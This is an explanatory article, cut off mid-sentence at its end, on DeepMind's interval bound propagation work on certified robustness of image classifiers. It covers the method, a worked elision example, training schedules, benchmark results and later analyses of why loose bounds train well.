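# DeepMind's interval bound propagation papers on training verifiably robust neural networks

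## The robustness problem and how interval bounds address it

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's outputs when its input may vary within a small range. It starts from a lower and an upper limit for every input value and carries both through the network layer by layer, so the final limits hold for every input in the range. IBP takes very little computation, but for an arbitrary network the limits are often too wide to prove anything. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) nevertheless used it to train image classifiers, and obtained stronger guarantees against small input changes than most slower methods with tighter limits had given.

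An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels, called an adversarial perturbation, can make such a network predict the wrong class, often with high confidence. Researchers proposed many defences, but a good number later failed. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, described an arms race in which attackers had broken many of the defences at one recent conference before the reviews were finished. They wanted a proof that a network is robust even against an attacker who knows everything about it.

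A proof of robustness requires an exact statement of what the attacker may do. In the DeepMind papers, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change any or all of the pixels, each independently, by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The permitted images form a ball in the maximum norm (also written ℓ∞), which measures the distance between two images by the largest difference in any single pixel. This ball is shaped like a box, with an interval of width 2ε for each pixel. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the papers consider radii up to 0.45, which is severe because at 0.5 an attacker could turn any image into uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they use 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Rotating an image or pasting an object into it will usually take it outside the box, where the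 guarantees do not apply.

### Why surviving an attack proves nothing

The common way to test a classifier is to attack it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a point in the box, computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel, and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any pixel that has left its permitted interval back to the edge and repeats the process. Aleksander Madry and colleagues built a popular defence, adversarial training, on this attack. It runs PGD at every training step and trains the network on the resulting images.

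If PGD finds an image that the network misclassifies, the network is not robust at that point, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so PGD is searching a box with 784 dimensions and checks only a tiny part of it.

Gowal and colleagues trained a medium-sized network with IBP at ε = 0.1 and attacked an image of an "eight" from the MNIST test set that the network classified correctly. After 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst image they found as an "eight". An exhaustive search then found a different image in the same box that the network classified as a "two".

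Plotting the loss around the original image revealed two reasons the attack had failed to find the misclassified image. The misclassified image sat in a corner of the plotted region, and a search tends to bounce between the region's edges without landing in the corner unless its steps become small enough. The gradient also pointed away from that corner over a large part of the region. More restarts might have helped with this "eight", but failed attacks could not have proved the network robust, however many were run.

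### Exact and incomplete verifiers

What has to hold is a statement about every point in the box: no wrong class's logit may exceed the true class's logit anywhere in it. Write x₀ for the original image and z_K for the logits of a network with K layers. The specification is then

z_K,y − z_K,true ≤ 0 for every wrong class y and every input within ε of x₀.

Equivalently, one can find the largest value the difference can reach in the box for each wrong class and check that none of these maxima is above zero. The same framework covers any requirement of the form cᵀz_K + d ≤ 0, where c is a fixed vector and d a fixed number. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) mentions two other examples: that an output should move in only one direction as some input grows, and that a network should never predict an unsafe label for a given set of inputs.

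Finding these maxima is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Given enough time, an exact (or complete) verifier finds them or determines whether they exceed zero. Most of these networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function whose maximum is easy to compute. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver represents each undecided unit with a binary variable and branches over the possibilities. With n undecided units, there may be 2ⁿ combinations. Dvijotham and colleagues noted in 2018 that work on exact methods had typically dealt with networks of a few hundred hidden units.

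An incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on the maximum instead of its exact value. If the bound is zero or less, the specification holds. If it is positive, the network may be unsafe, or the bound may be too loose to prove a property that is true, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) note in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*. IBP is an incomplete verifier. Incomplete verifiers are attractive because they are fast, and a fast enough bound can be computed inside the training loop and reduced along with the ordinary loss.

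Several groups were already doing this by 2018. Wong and Kolter used a convex relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with a region between straight lines, and trained an MNIST classifier with a proven error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018), Mirman, Gehr and Vechev adapted a program analysis technique that runs a computation on whole sets of values. Their "interval domain" is the same bound as IBP. Dvijotham and colleagues also used this bound in their "constant verifier", the most basic option in a scheme whose main proposal was a second network that learns to produce tighter bounds. The three primary contributors to that work, Sven Gowal, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Robert Stanforth, then returned to the basic option with other colleagues in a preprint of October 2018, which offered its results as a baseline. A revised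 version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019. It added Relja Arandjelović as an author, experiments on photographs of house numbers and on a downscaled version of ImageNet, and a bolder thesis, that networks adapt during training until the loose bound becomes tight. Both versions contributed a different loss, a training schedule, and a refinement at the last layer called elision, but neither presented the interval bound itself as new.

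### Three error rates

Comparing such classifiers requires three measures. *Standard error* is the share of unaltered test images that the network misclassifies. *PGD error* is the share that it misclassifies after a PGD attack alters them. PGD can miss some failures, so this is a lower bound on the true worst-case error. *Verified error* is the share of test images that the verifier cannot prove safe, and is an upper bound on the true worst-case error.

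The gap between PGD error and verified error can be very large. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Dvijotham and colleagues reported a standard error of 0.60%, a PGD error of 4.66% and a verified error of 100% for an adversarially trained network. The verified error means that the verifier could not prove any image safe, not that an attack exists for every image. A network trained by Wong and Kolter's method looked about equally robust under attack, with a standard error of 1.80% and a PGD error of 4.11%, but its verified error was 5.82%, low enough to provide a useful guarantee.

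Verified error depends on the verifier as well as the network, which complicates comparisons between training methods. A network trained against one bounding procedure is often easy to verify with that procedure but hard to verify with any other. Gowal and colleagues therefore scored the networks with an exact MIP verifier, allowing up to ten minutes per image. If time ran out, they tried a simpler linear program, and if that failed too, they counted the image as attackable. The reported error may therefore be slightly too high. For a small MNIST network trained with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, the solver timed out on 3, 18 and 58 of the 10,000 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the reported error for that network is at most 0.58 percentage points too high.

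### Propagating the intervals

IBP begins with the box around the image. Each pixel has a centre μ, which is its original value, and a radius r, which is ε. IBP then computes the centre and radius of every unit in the next layer, which can be one of two kinds.

An affine layer, such as a fully connected or convolutional layer, computes Wz + b, where z holds the incoming values, W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Write each incoming value as z_j = μ_j + δ_j, where δ_j is a deviation no larger than r_j in either direction. Output unit i then equals

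Σ_j W_ij μ_j + b_i + Σ_j W_ij δ_j.

The first two terms do not vary. The last sum is largest when every deviation has its full size and the same sign as its weight, which gives Σ_j |W_ij| r_j. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value, which is the same amount below zero. For the layer as a whole,

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive.

The other kind of layer applies an activation function h to each unit separately. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so if the input ranges from l = μ − r to u = μ + r, the output ranges from h(l) to h(u). The computation then switches back to centres and radii for the next affine layer.

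Switching to the centre and radius form for affine layers saves time because it halves the number of matrix multiplications, which take up most of the running time. Working with lower and upper limits throughout would require four multiplications per layer, because W would have to be split into its positive and negative parts and each part multiplied by both sets of limits. The centre and radius form requires two, one by W and one by |W|. An ordinary forward pass requires one per affine layer, so computing all the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes. When Gowal and colleagues trained their small MNIST network, a pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training and 3.5 seconds with IBP.

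Interval bounds are quick to compute, but they are loose because they ignore how units depend on one another. Each rule above gives the narrowest possible interval for a single unit if its incoming values can vary independently within their intervals. But two hidden units that depend on the same pixels may always rise together, or one may fall whenever the other rises, and their intervals don't record this. The next layer's bound therefore allows for combinations of values that no image in the original box could produce, and the excess can build up from layer to layer.

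Another way to see this is through the bound of Dvijotham and colleagues, which attaches a multiplier to each equation linking one layer to the next. The bound is valid for any choice of multipliers, but a good choice makes it tight. The constant verifier sets them all to zero, which removes the linking equations and leaves only the intervals.

### Elision and a worked example

At the last layer some of the lost information is easy to recover. Plain IBP computes limits for each logit separately, then takes the upper limit of the wrong class's logit minus the lower limit of the true class's. These two extremes may require the same hidden unit to be high for one logit and low for the other. Yet the last layer is affine and the specification is linear, so the two can be merged into a single linear function of the last hidden layer. Substituting z_K = Wz_{K−1} + b into cᵀz_K + d gives

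c′ᵀz_{K−1} + d′, with c′ = Wᵀc and d′ = cᵀb + d.

Gowal and colleagues subtract the true class's weights from the wrong class's weights before computing the bound, a step they call elision of the last layer. The resulting bound is never worse than the bound computed without elision.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Take the input (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.1. The hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The true class has logit A = h₁ + h₂ and its only rival has logit B = 2h₁ + 0.1. At the original input A is 1.2 and B is 0.5, so the network is right by a margin of 0.7. The propagation rules give these intervals:

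| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | [0.5, 0.7] |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | [0.3, 0.5] |
| h₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | [0, 0.4] |
| h₂ | 1.0 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| A | 1.2 | 0.4 | [0.8, 1.6] |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | [0.1, 0.9] |

Neither ReLU changes anything here, because x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are never negative in this box. Without elision, the upper bound on B − A is 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, which is positive, so the verifier cannot certify the input. But B − A can't actually reach 0.1, because B is 0.9 only if h₁ is 0.4, and A is 0.8 only if h₁ is 0.

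Elision removes this contradiction by subtracting first, which gives B − A = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, where h₁ appears only once. The largest value of B − A over the hidden intervals is 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the input is now verified.

The bound is still not exact, because elision accounts for the dependence between the two logits but not the dependence between the two hidden units. The bound combines h₁ = 0.4 with h₂ = 0.8, but no permitted input produces both. h₁ reaches 0.4 only at (0.7, 0.3), where h₂ is 1.0. In terms of the inputs, B − A is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.1, which simplifies to 0.1 − 2x₂, so the true maximum is −0.5, at x₂ = 0.3.

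How much elision helps in practice depends on the network's size. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST models at ε = 0.4 with and without elision, ten times each. For their small model, trained with a softplus loss, elision lowered the verified error computed with IBP by 3.88 percentage points, or 12.9% in relative terms. The gains were less visible in the larger models, which the researchers took as a sign that networks with more capacity can adapt to make the bounds tight.

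## Training against the bound, and the verified results

The interval bound consists of matrix multiplications, absolute values and activation functions, so gradient descent can lower it like any other training loss. Gowal and colleagues built their loss from cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers, which is small when the true class's logit is far above the others and grows as they catch up:

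ℓ(z, true) = log(1 + Σ exp(z_y − z_true)), summed over every wrong class y.

They apply it once to the ordinary logits z_K of the unaltered image and once to a set of worst-case logits ẑ_K(ε), in which the true class has its lower limit and every other class has its upper limit. The training loss is a weighted average of the two,

L = κ ℓ(z_K, true) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ_K(ε), true),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second rewards robustness. If ε is zero the two terms are the same, and the formula reduces to standard training.

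Cross-entropy rises when a wrong class's logit increases relative to the true class's, and no image in the box can make that relative logit higher than it is in the worst-case logits. The second term is therefore an upper bound on the loss at every permitted image. Minimising such a bound is called certified training, or verified training in the DeepMind papers. Elision is easy to include because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, and elision gives tighter bounds on those differences.

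In the two-input network from the worked example, the wrong class's logit minus the true class's was −0.7 at the original input, and the upper bound on this difference with elision was −0.3. The corresponding losses are log(1 + e^−0.7) ≈ 0.40 and log(1 + e^−0.3) ≈ 0.55, so κ = 1/2 gives a training loss of 0.48. The true worst case in the box, −0.5, has a loss of 0.47, so the bound overstates the worst-case loss by about 0.08. Without elision, the upper bound would be +0.1 and the loss 0.74. With elision, the verifier can already certify this input, but the loss is still well above zero, so training would keep widening the margin.

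Mirman et al. and Dvijotham et al. had used a different penalty. They applied the softplus function, log(1 + eᵈ), to the difference d for each wrong class and summed the results. With two classes, this is identical to cross-entropy. With ten, softplus lets each wrong class influence the weight updates independently, whereas cross-entropy limits their combined influence, most of which comes from the wrong class with the largest d.

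### Raising ε and lowering κ

Minimising this loss with ε at its full value from the first step does not work, because the rule r′ = |W| r makes the intervals grow too quickly from layer to layer. Suppose a unit has 100 incoming connections, with weights of size 0.1 and random sign, and the incoming values are all about 1. At the interval's centre, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 1 in size. The radii can't cancel because the rule uses the absolute value of every weight, so the unit's radius is ten times that of its inputs. After a few such layers, the intervals are far wider than the values they enclose, and the worst-case logits carry almost no information about the image. Gowal and colleagues say this explosion of the intermediate bounds, which can be worse in larger models, is the main reason to schedule ε carefully.

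Their remedy is to start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly. An affine layer's output radii are proportional to its input radii, so a small ε keeps the intervals narrow while the network learns to classify, and the weights can then adjust as the intervals widen. On MNIST, training lasts 60,000 steps. The first 2,000 are standard training, ε rises linearly over the next 10,000, and the rest use the full ε. On CIFAR-10, training lasts 100,000 steps, with 5,000 of standard training followed by 50,000 in which ε rises.

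Over the same period κ falls from 1, where only the ordinary loss counts, to its final value. The researchers recommend a final value of 1/2 in the main text, but according to the supplement they tried both 0 and 1/2 and kept the better result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested both values when they retrained the large CIFAR-10 network with plain IBP at 8/255 for *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP. With κ ending at 1/2, standard error was 49.01% and verified error 72.68%. With κ ending at 0, they were 58.43% and 70.81%, so verified error was about two points lower but standard error was more than nine points higher.

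The final training radius is usually larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained this way generalise better. A margin that holds for a somewhat larger box around training images is more likely to hold for the smaller box around new images. On MNIST, training at a radius of 0.2 gave their best result at a test radius of 0.1, and training at 0.4 gave their best results at test radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they trained at a radius 10% larger than the test radius.

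### Which parts of the recipe mattered

To measure how much each part contributes, Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, a radius they chose to be difficult for the method. They trained each combination of parts ten times and computed verified error with IBP itself. The table gives the medians.

| Network | Softplus | Softplus and elision | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy and elision |
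|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

All of these runs used the ε schedule. Without it, no network trained successfully, and the best accuracy was 11.35%, which is the score for answering "one" to every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are ones. A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, so training can easily produce one when the robustness term outweighs the rest of the loss.

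Switching to cross-entropy reduced verified error at every network size. Adding elision then reduced it by only 0.73 points for the small network and 0.06 for the large one. The 0.06-point difference is too small to mean much, because the middle half of the large network's cross-entropy runs ranged from 15.73% to 17.11%. Going from the small to the large network with the plain softplus loss cut verified error by almost 12 points, more than twice what cross-entropy and elision together achieved on the small network.

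### The cost of training

Large networks were affordable because each training step was cheap. On the small MNIST network, with a single Titan Xp graphics card, one epoch (a pass through the training data) took the following time:

| Training method | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 seconds |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds |
| Adversarial training, seven PGD steps | 8.5 seconds |
| Eric Wong and colleagues' method | 2 minutes |

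The last method is a 2018 refinement of Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation. IBP is about 34 times faster, even though the other method was timed with a random projection meant to speed it up. IBP is also faster than adversarial training, because its two extra passes take less time than seven attack steps.

Each training step takes little computation, but a full run can take a lot. Gowal and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 100 epochs on one graphics card, but trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 epochs, in batches of 1,600 images, on 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units. At 8/255, the longer CIFAR-10 run gave a verified error of 67.96%, compared with 71.70% for 350 epochs with batches of 50. Longer training helped less on SVHN, where the verified error after 240 epochs was within one percentage point of the error after 2,200.

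### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The experiments used three convolutional networks. For CIFAR-10, the small one has 8,300 hidden units, the medium one 47,000 and the large one 230,000. The small and medium networks copy architectures from Wong and colleagues, whose method the DeepMind researchers could not scale to the large one. The researchers measured PGD error using 200 steps and 10 random restarts, and verified error using the MIP solver, counting unresolved images as failures.

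Gowal and colleagues reran adversarial training and Wong and colleagues' method on their own networks and collected published results for other methods. One of these results came from Kai Xiao and colleagues, who train networks to have few ReLU units whose on or off state is uncertain, so that a MIP solver has fewer units to branch on. The table compares IBP with adversarial training and with whichever competing certified method had the lowest verified error. "Rerun" marks results that the DeepMind researchers produced themselves. A dash means there is no figure. For adversarial training, this is because the solver could not improve on the trivial upper bound of 100% in the time allowed.

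| Test and radius | Method | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| | Wong and colleagues (rerun) | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| | Adversarial training (rerun) | 0.59% | 1.34% | – |
| MNIST, 0.2 | IBP | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% |
| | Wong and colleagues (rerun) | 3.22% | 6.93% | 7.27% |
| | Adversarial training (rerun) | 0.70% | 2.39% | – |
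| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 2.67% | 7.95% | 19.32% |
| | Adversarial training (rerun) | 0.70% | 3.73% | – |
| MNIST, 0.4 | IBP | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% |
| | Adversarial training (rerun) | 0.70% | 5.52% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| | Wong and colleagues | 31.72% | – | 46.11% |
| | Adversarial training (rerun) | 15.54% | 42.01% | – |
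| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| | Dvijotham and colleagues | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |
| | Adversarial training (rerun) | 20.33% | 75.95% | – |
| SVHN, 0.01 | IBP | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% |
| | Dvijotham and colleagues | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| | Adversarial training (rerun) | 6.18% | 29.06% | – |

IBP's clearest success is on MNIST at the larger radii. At 0.3, it more than halved the best earlier verified error and also had a lower standard error. The comparison with Xiao and colleagues is fair because they also used an exact solver. Most of the other published figures come from looser verifiers and may overstate the true error. For example, Wong and colleagues published 43.10% at this radius, but a rerun of their method gave 26.92% when scored with the exact solver. Some of IBP's apparent lead over published results therefore comes from better verification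 after training.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's verified error of 49.98% was almost four points worse than the 46.11% Wong and colleagues had published. An exact solver could only have lowered their figure, so the gap may be slightly larger. IBP was only two images in 10,000 behind the rerun of their method, which reached 49.96%, but it needed a much bigger network to get that close. On the small and medium architectures, IBP's verified errors were 56.43% and 54.78%, compared with the 52.75% and 46.59% Wong and colleagues had published for the same two. Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that the older method works better at small radii. The SVHN result is effectively a tie, since the 0.04-point difference is about ten images in a test set of 26,000.

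IBP training reduced accuracy on unaltered images, slightly on MNIST and substantially on the other datasets. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the error was 16.66% with standard training and 50.51% for the IBP network at a radius of 8/255. Adversarial training also had a lower error than IBP on unaltered images in every test, and a lower PGD error in all but one. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it held only for networks of the sizes tested. Madry and colleagues had published a PGD error of 52.96% for adversarial training at that radius, using a weaker attack of 20 steps without restarts. The large IBP network's error under that attack was 60.1%.

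### Downscaled ImageNet

To test how far the method would scale, Gowal and colleagues trained a wide residual network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes. The network had 1.8 million hidden units, almost eight times as many as the large CIFAR-10 model. That was too many for the exact solver, so the verified error comes from IBP alone. The radius was 1/255, or one brightness level.

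| Training method | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.84% | 100.00% | – |
| Adversarial training | 51.52% | 70.03% | – |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

A classifier that gives the same answer for every image is right once in 1,000 times, and altering the image never changes its answer, so its verified error is 99.9%. The IBP network did better, with proofs for about 6% of the images, and the researchers knew of no earlier network with any such guarantee on ImageNet. This is evidence that the bound can stay informative in a network of that size, but the classifier was not usable because it was wrong on 84% of unaltered images. The adversarially trained network made fewer errors under attack than the IBP network made with no attack. A better verifier could have lowered the IBP network's verified error by at most three percentage points, because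 PGD had already found failures on 90.88% of the images.

### Two figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The first preprint, from October 2018, reported a verified error of 72.91% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Later versions, including the ICCV paper, reported 67.96%. Longer training seems to be one cause of the improvement, since training for only 350 epochs gave 71.70% in the supplement. The large network's last hidden layer had also grown from 200 to 512 units.

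Zhang and colleagues give another cause in a footnote to their main results table. Citing communication with the DeepMind researchers, they write that the better result required an additional adversarial training loss, computed on images found by PGD, and that without it the verified error was 72.91% with the exact solver, or 73.52% with IBP's own bound. Sven Gowal and Robert Stanforth co-wrote Zhang's paper and were primary contributors to the IBP papers, so the footnote is unlikely to be a misunderstanding.

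The published formula has no such term. Both the ICCV paper and the final preprint give the two-part loss set out above, and neither mentions PGD as part of IBP training. The README of Google DeepMind's code repository, *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, mentions PGD only as a way to evaluate finished networks, though a README need not list every option in the training script. The README does identify the network in question. Its released model for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 49.49% and an IBP-verified accuracy of 31.56%, which exactly match the ICCV paper's 50.51% standard error and the 68.44% verified error it gives for IBP alone.

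Zhang and colleagues' retraining experiments also suggest that the formula is incomplete for this network. They tried three κ schedules with plain IBP and obtained verified errors between 70.81% and 72.68%, measured with the IBP bound and all more than two points above 68.44%. The supplement does not specify whether the 350-epoch run included the PGD loss, so it is unclear how much that loss, the longer training and the wider layer each contributed to the improvement.

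None of this weakens the guarantee for the released network, because a verifier checks the finished weights, regardless of how they were trained. It does affect the comparison between methods. With a verified error of 67.96%, IBP is 5.4 points ahead of the 73.33% that Dvijotham and colleagues obtained at a slightly smaller radius. At 72.91%, its lead is 0.4 points, though it would still be more than five points ahead of the 78.22% that Wong and colleagues had published, which is the baseline in the ICCV paper's list of contributions.

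## Why a looser bound trained better networks

On most of the benchmarks above, IBP beat methods whose bounds are tighter on an ordinary network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) calls this a paradox.

### How a linear relaxation bounds a ReLU

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1. IBP records only that the output lies in [0, 1], so any output in that range may go with any input. A linear relaxation uses two lines instead:

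αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values of 0 and 1 at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the ReLU. In a plot of output against input, IBP's box has an area of 2, while the region between the lines has an area of 1 for every α. For a general interval from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). A unit that is on or off throughout its interval is already linear and needs no relaxation.

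Because the lines depend on z, later layers can cancel terms that share an input. Take x in [−1, 1], hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), and the output h₁ − h₂. IBP gives h₁ the interval [0, 1] and h₂ the interval [0, 2], so its upper bound on the output is 1. Reaching that bound would require x to be 1 in h₁ and −1 in h₂ at the same time. The relaxation replaces h₁ with its upper line, (x + 1)/2, and h₂ equals x + 1 because its ReLU is always on. The output is therefore at most −(x + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 0, the true maximum. In a deeper network, the method repeats the substitution layer by layer until the bound is written in terms of the input pixels.

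At the ends of the interval, though, the lines can be looser than the box. With α = 1, the lower line allows an output of −1, although a ReLU is never negative. Wong and Kolter's relaxation gives both lines the same slope, here 1/2, so its lower line allows −1/2. CROWN, a relaxation that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, sets α to 0 or 1, whichever makes the region smaller. Linear relaxations therefore usually, but not always, give tighter final bounds than IBP.

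### Networks adapt to the interval bound

Gowal and colleagues argued that the network changes during training until the interval bound fits it. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 13 points in a square, and mapped its real outputs by sampling many inputs from the box around one point. The interval bounds were very loose at first and tightened during training. For the image classifiers, they compared the verified error from IBP alone with that from the exact verifier on the same networks.

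| Test and radius | IBP | Exact verifier (MIP) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

The exact verifier proves hardly any more images safe than IBP does on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it proves almost six more in every hundred on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. This is presumably because a small box adds less to the loss, so training adapts the weights to the bound less. Error rates are a coarse measure of tightness because even a loose bound can certify an image that the network classifies by a wide margin.

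Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea with other verifiers. They trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP and computed each network's verified error in three ways.

| Test and radius | IBP | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
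| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

The normally tighter methods did worse everywhere, and on MNIST at 0.4 they proved almost nothing. The lower lines they use to bound each ReLU probably explain much of this. If training has removed most of the cancellation between hidden units, tracking how those units depend on the input barely tightens the bounds, while the lower lines still allow negative outputs, which a ReLU can't produce.

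A loose bound can work because the network adapts to it during training. But a network could also adapt to a tighter bound such as CROWN, so adaptation doesn't explain why the loose bound works better.

### Is the problem regularisation or optimisation?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on linear relaxations over-regularises the network, keeping its weights too small to fit the data. They trained a small MNIST network by Eric Wong and colleagues' method, raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs, and tracked the size of the weights in the second convolutional layer. The weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error climbed. Under CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing and the verified error rose little. This is suggestive, but it covers only one layer of one network and the comparison is with CROWN-IBP, not plain IBP. The small weights may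 also be a result of the poor training rather than its cause.

They also observe that IBP can be viewed as training a slightly enlarged ReLU network, which is easy to optimise. The limits before each activation are

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b and l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Stacking l and u into one vector turns this into an ordinary affine layer, followed by an ordinary ReLU. Minimising the interval bound therefore amounts to training a ReLU network of the same depth and twice the width, with shared weights. A linear relaxation also has to compute slopes such as u/(u − l), which depend on the weights of all the earlier layers.

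Jovanović and colleagues offer a stronger reason to blame optimisation. hBox, one of the relaxations they studied, treats a ReLU as IBP does if the unit may be either on or off, and keeps the exact link to the input elsewhere. On any given network, it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The network with the lowest possible verified error under IBP therefore has no higher verified error under hBox, so a perfect optimiser would never do worse with hBox than with IBP. Yet hBox did worse in all six of their experiments.

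They trace the failure to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights. The first is continuity. Consider the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a single adjustable weight w. At w = 0, CROWN uses a lower slope of 0 and the lower bound is 1. Just above w = 0, it switches to a slope of 1 and the bound drops to almost 0. Gradient descent can step across such a jump because the gradient on one side contains no information about the loss on the other. hBox also has jumps, at the points where a unit becomes permanently on. Neither IBP nor Wong and Kolter's relaxation has any.

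The other property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bound becomes when the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ. Under IBP, every limit is a piecewise linear function of δ. Under CROWN and Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the slopes multiply from layer to layer and produce ratios of polynomials. With M units in every layer, the first ReLU and the affine layer after it give a degree of up to 2M, and each further ReLU and affine pair can multiply the degree by 3M. For two hidden layers and M = 100, the worst-case degree is 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

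The next table lists these properties alongside the results for convolutional networks. Tightness was measured on an MNIST network with standard training. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of images certified at each radius, so a higher value means a tighter bound. Each verified error was computed with the same bound used in training. The CROWN-IBP bound here uses intervals for the hidden units and CROWN for the outputs. CROWN itself ran out of memory on CIFAR-10.

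| Bound | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 13.2% | 71.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 16.3% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 2.15 | No | No | 24.6% | 75.7% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | Yes | No | 30.2% | 77.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 29.8% | – |

Only IBP has both favourable properties, and it did best in five of the six experiments. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, where the CROWN-IBP bound was 0.7 points ahead. But the two properties don't explain how the other methods rank. The CROWN-IBP bound has neither property, yet in all six experiments it beat Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which is tighter and has one of them.

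Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of discontinuity more directly by deliberately loosening IBP. They widened its intervals by a fixed amount before every ReLU, then compared this with versions that widened them by a smaller amount that jumped as the weights changed. With a widening of up to 1, the verified error on MNIST was 20.0% for the continuous version, 18.2% for the version with the fewest jumps and 43.0% for the one with the most. With a widening of 0.01, the jumps did no visible harm. Discontinuity can therefore ruin training, but the benefit of tighter intervals outweighed the harm from a few jumps. The existing relaxations were difficult to repair because removing one defect tended to create another or loosen the bound, and no repaired version beat IBP.

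### When intervals become tight, and what it costs

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, asked what a network must look like for the interval bound to be exact. They began with deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and an input radius ε for every pixel, the vectors of true and interval output radii are

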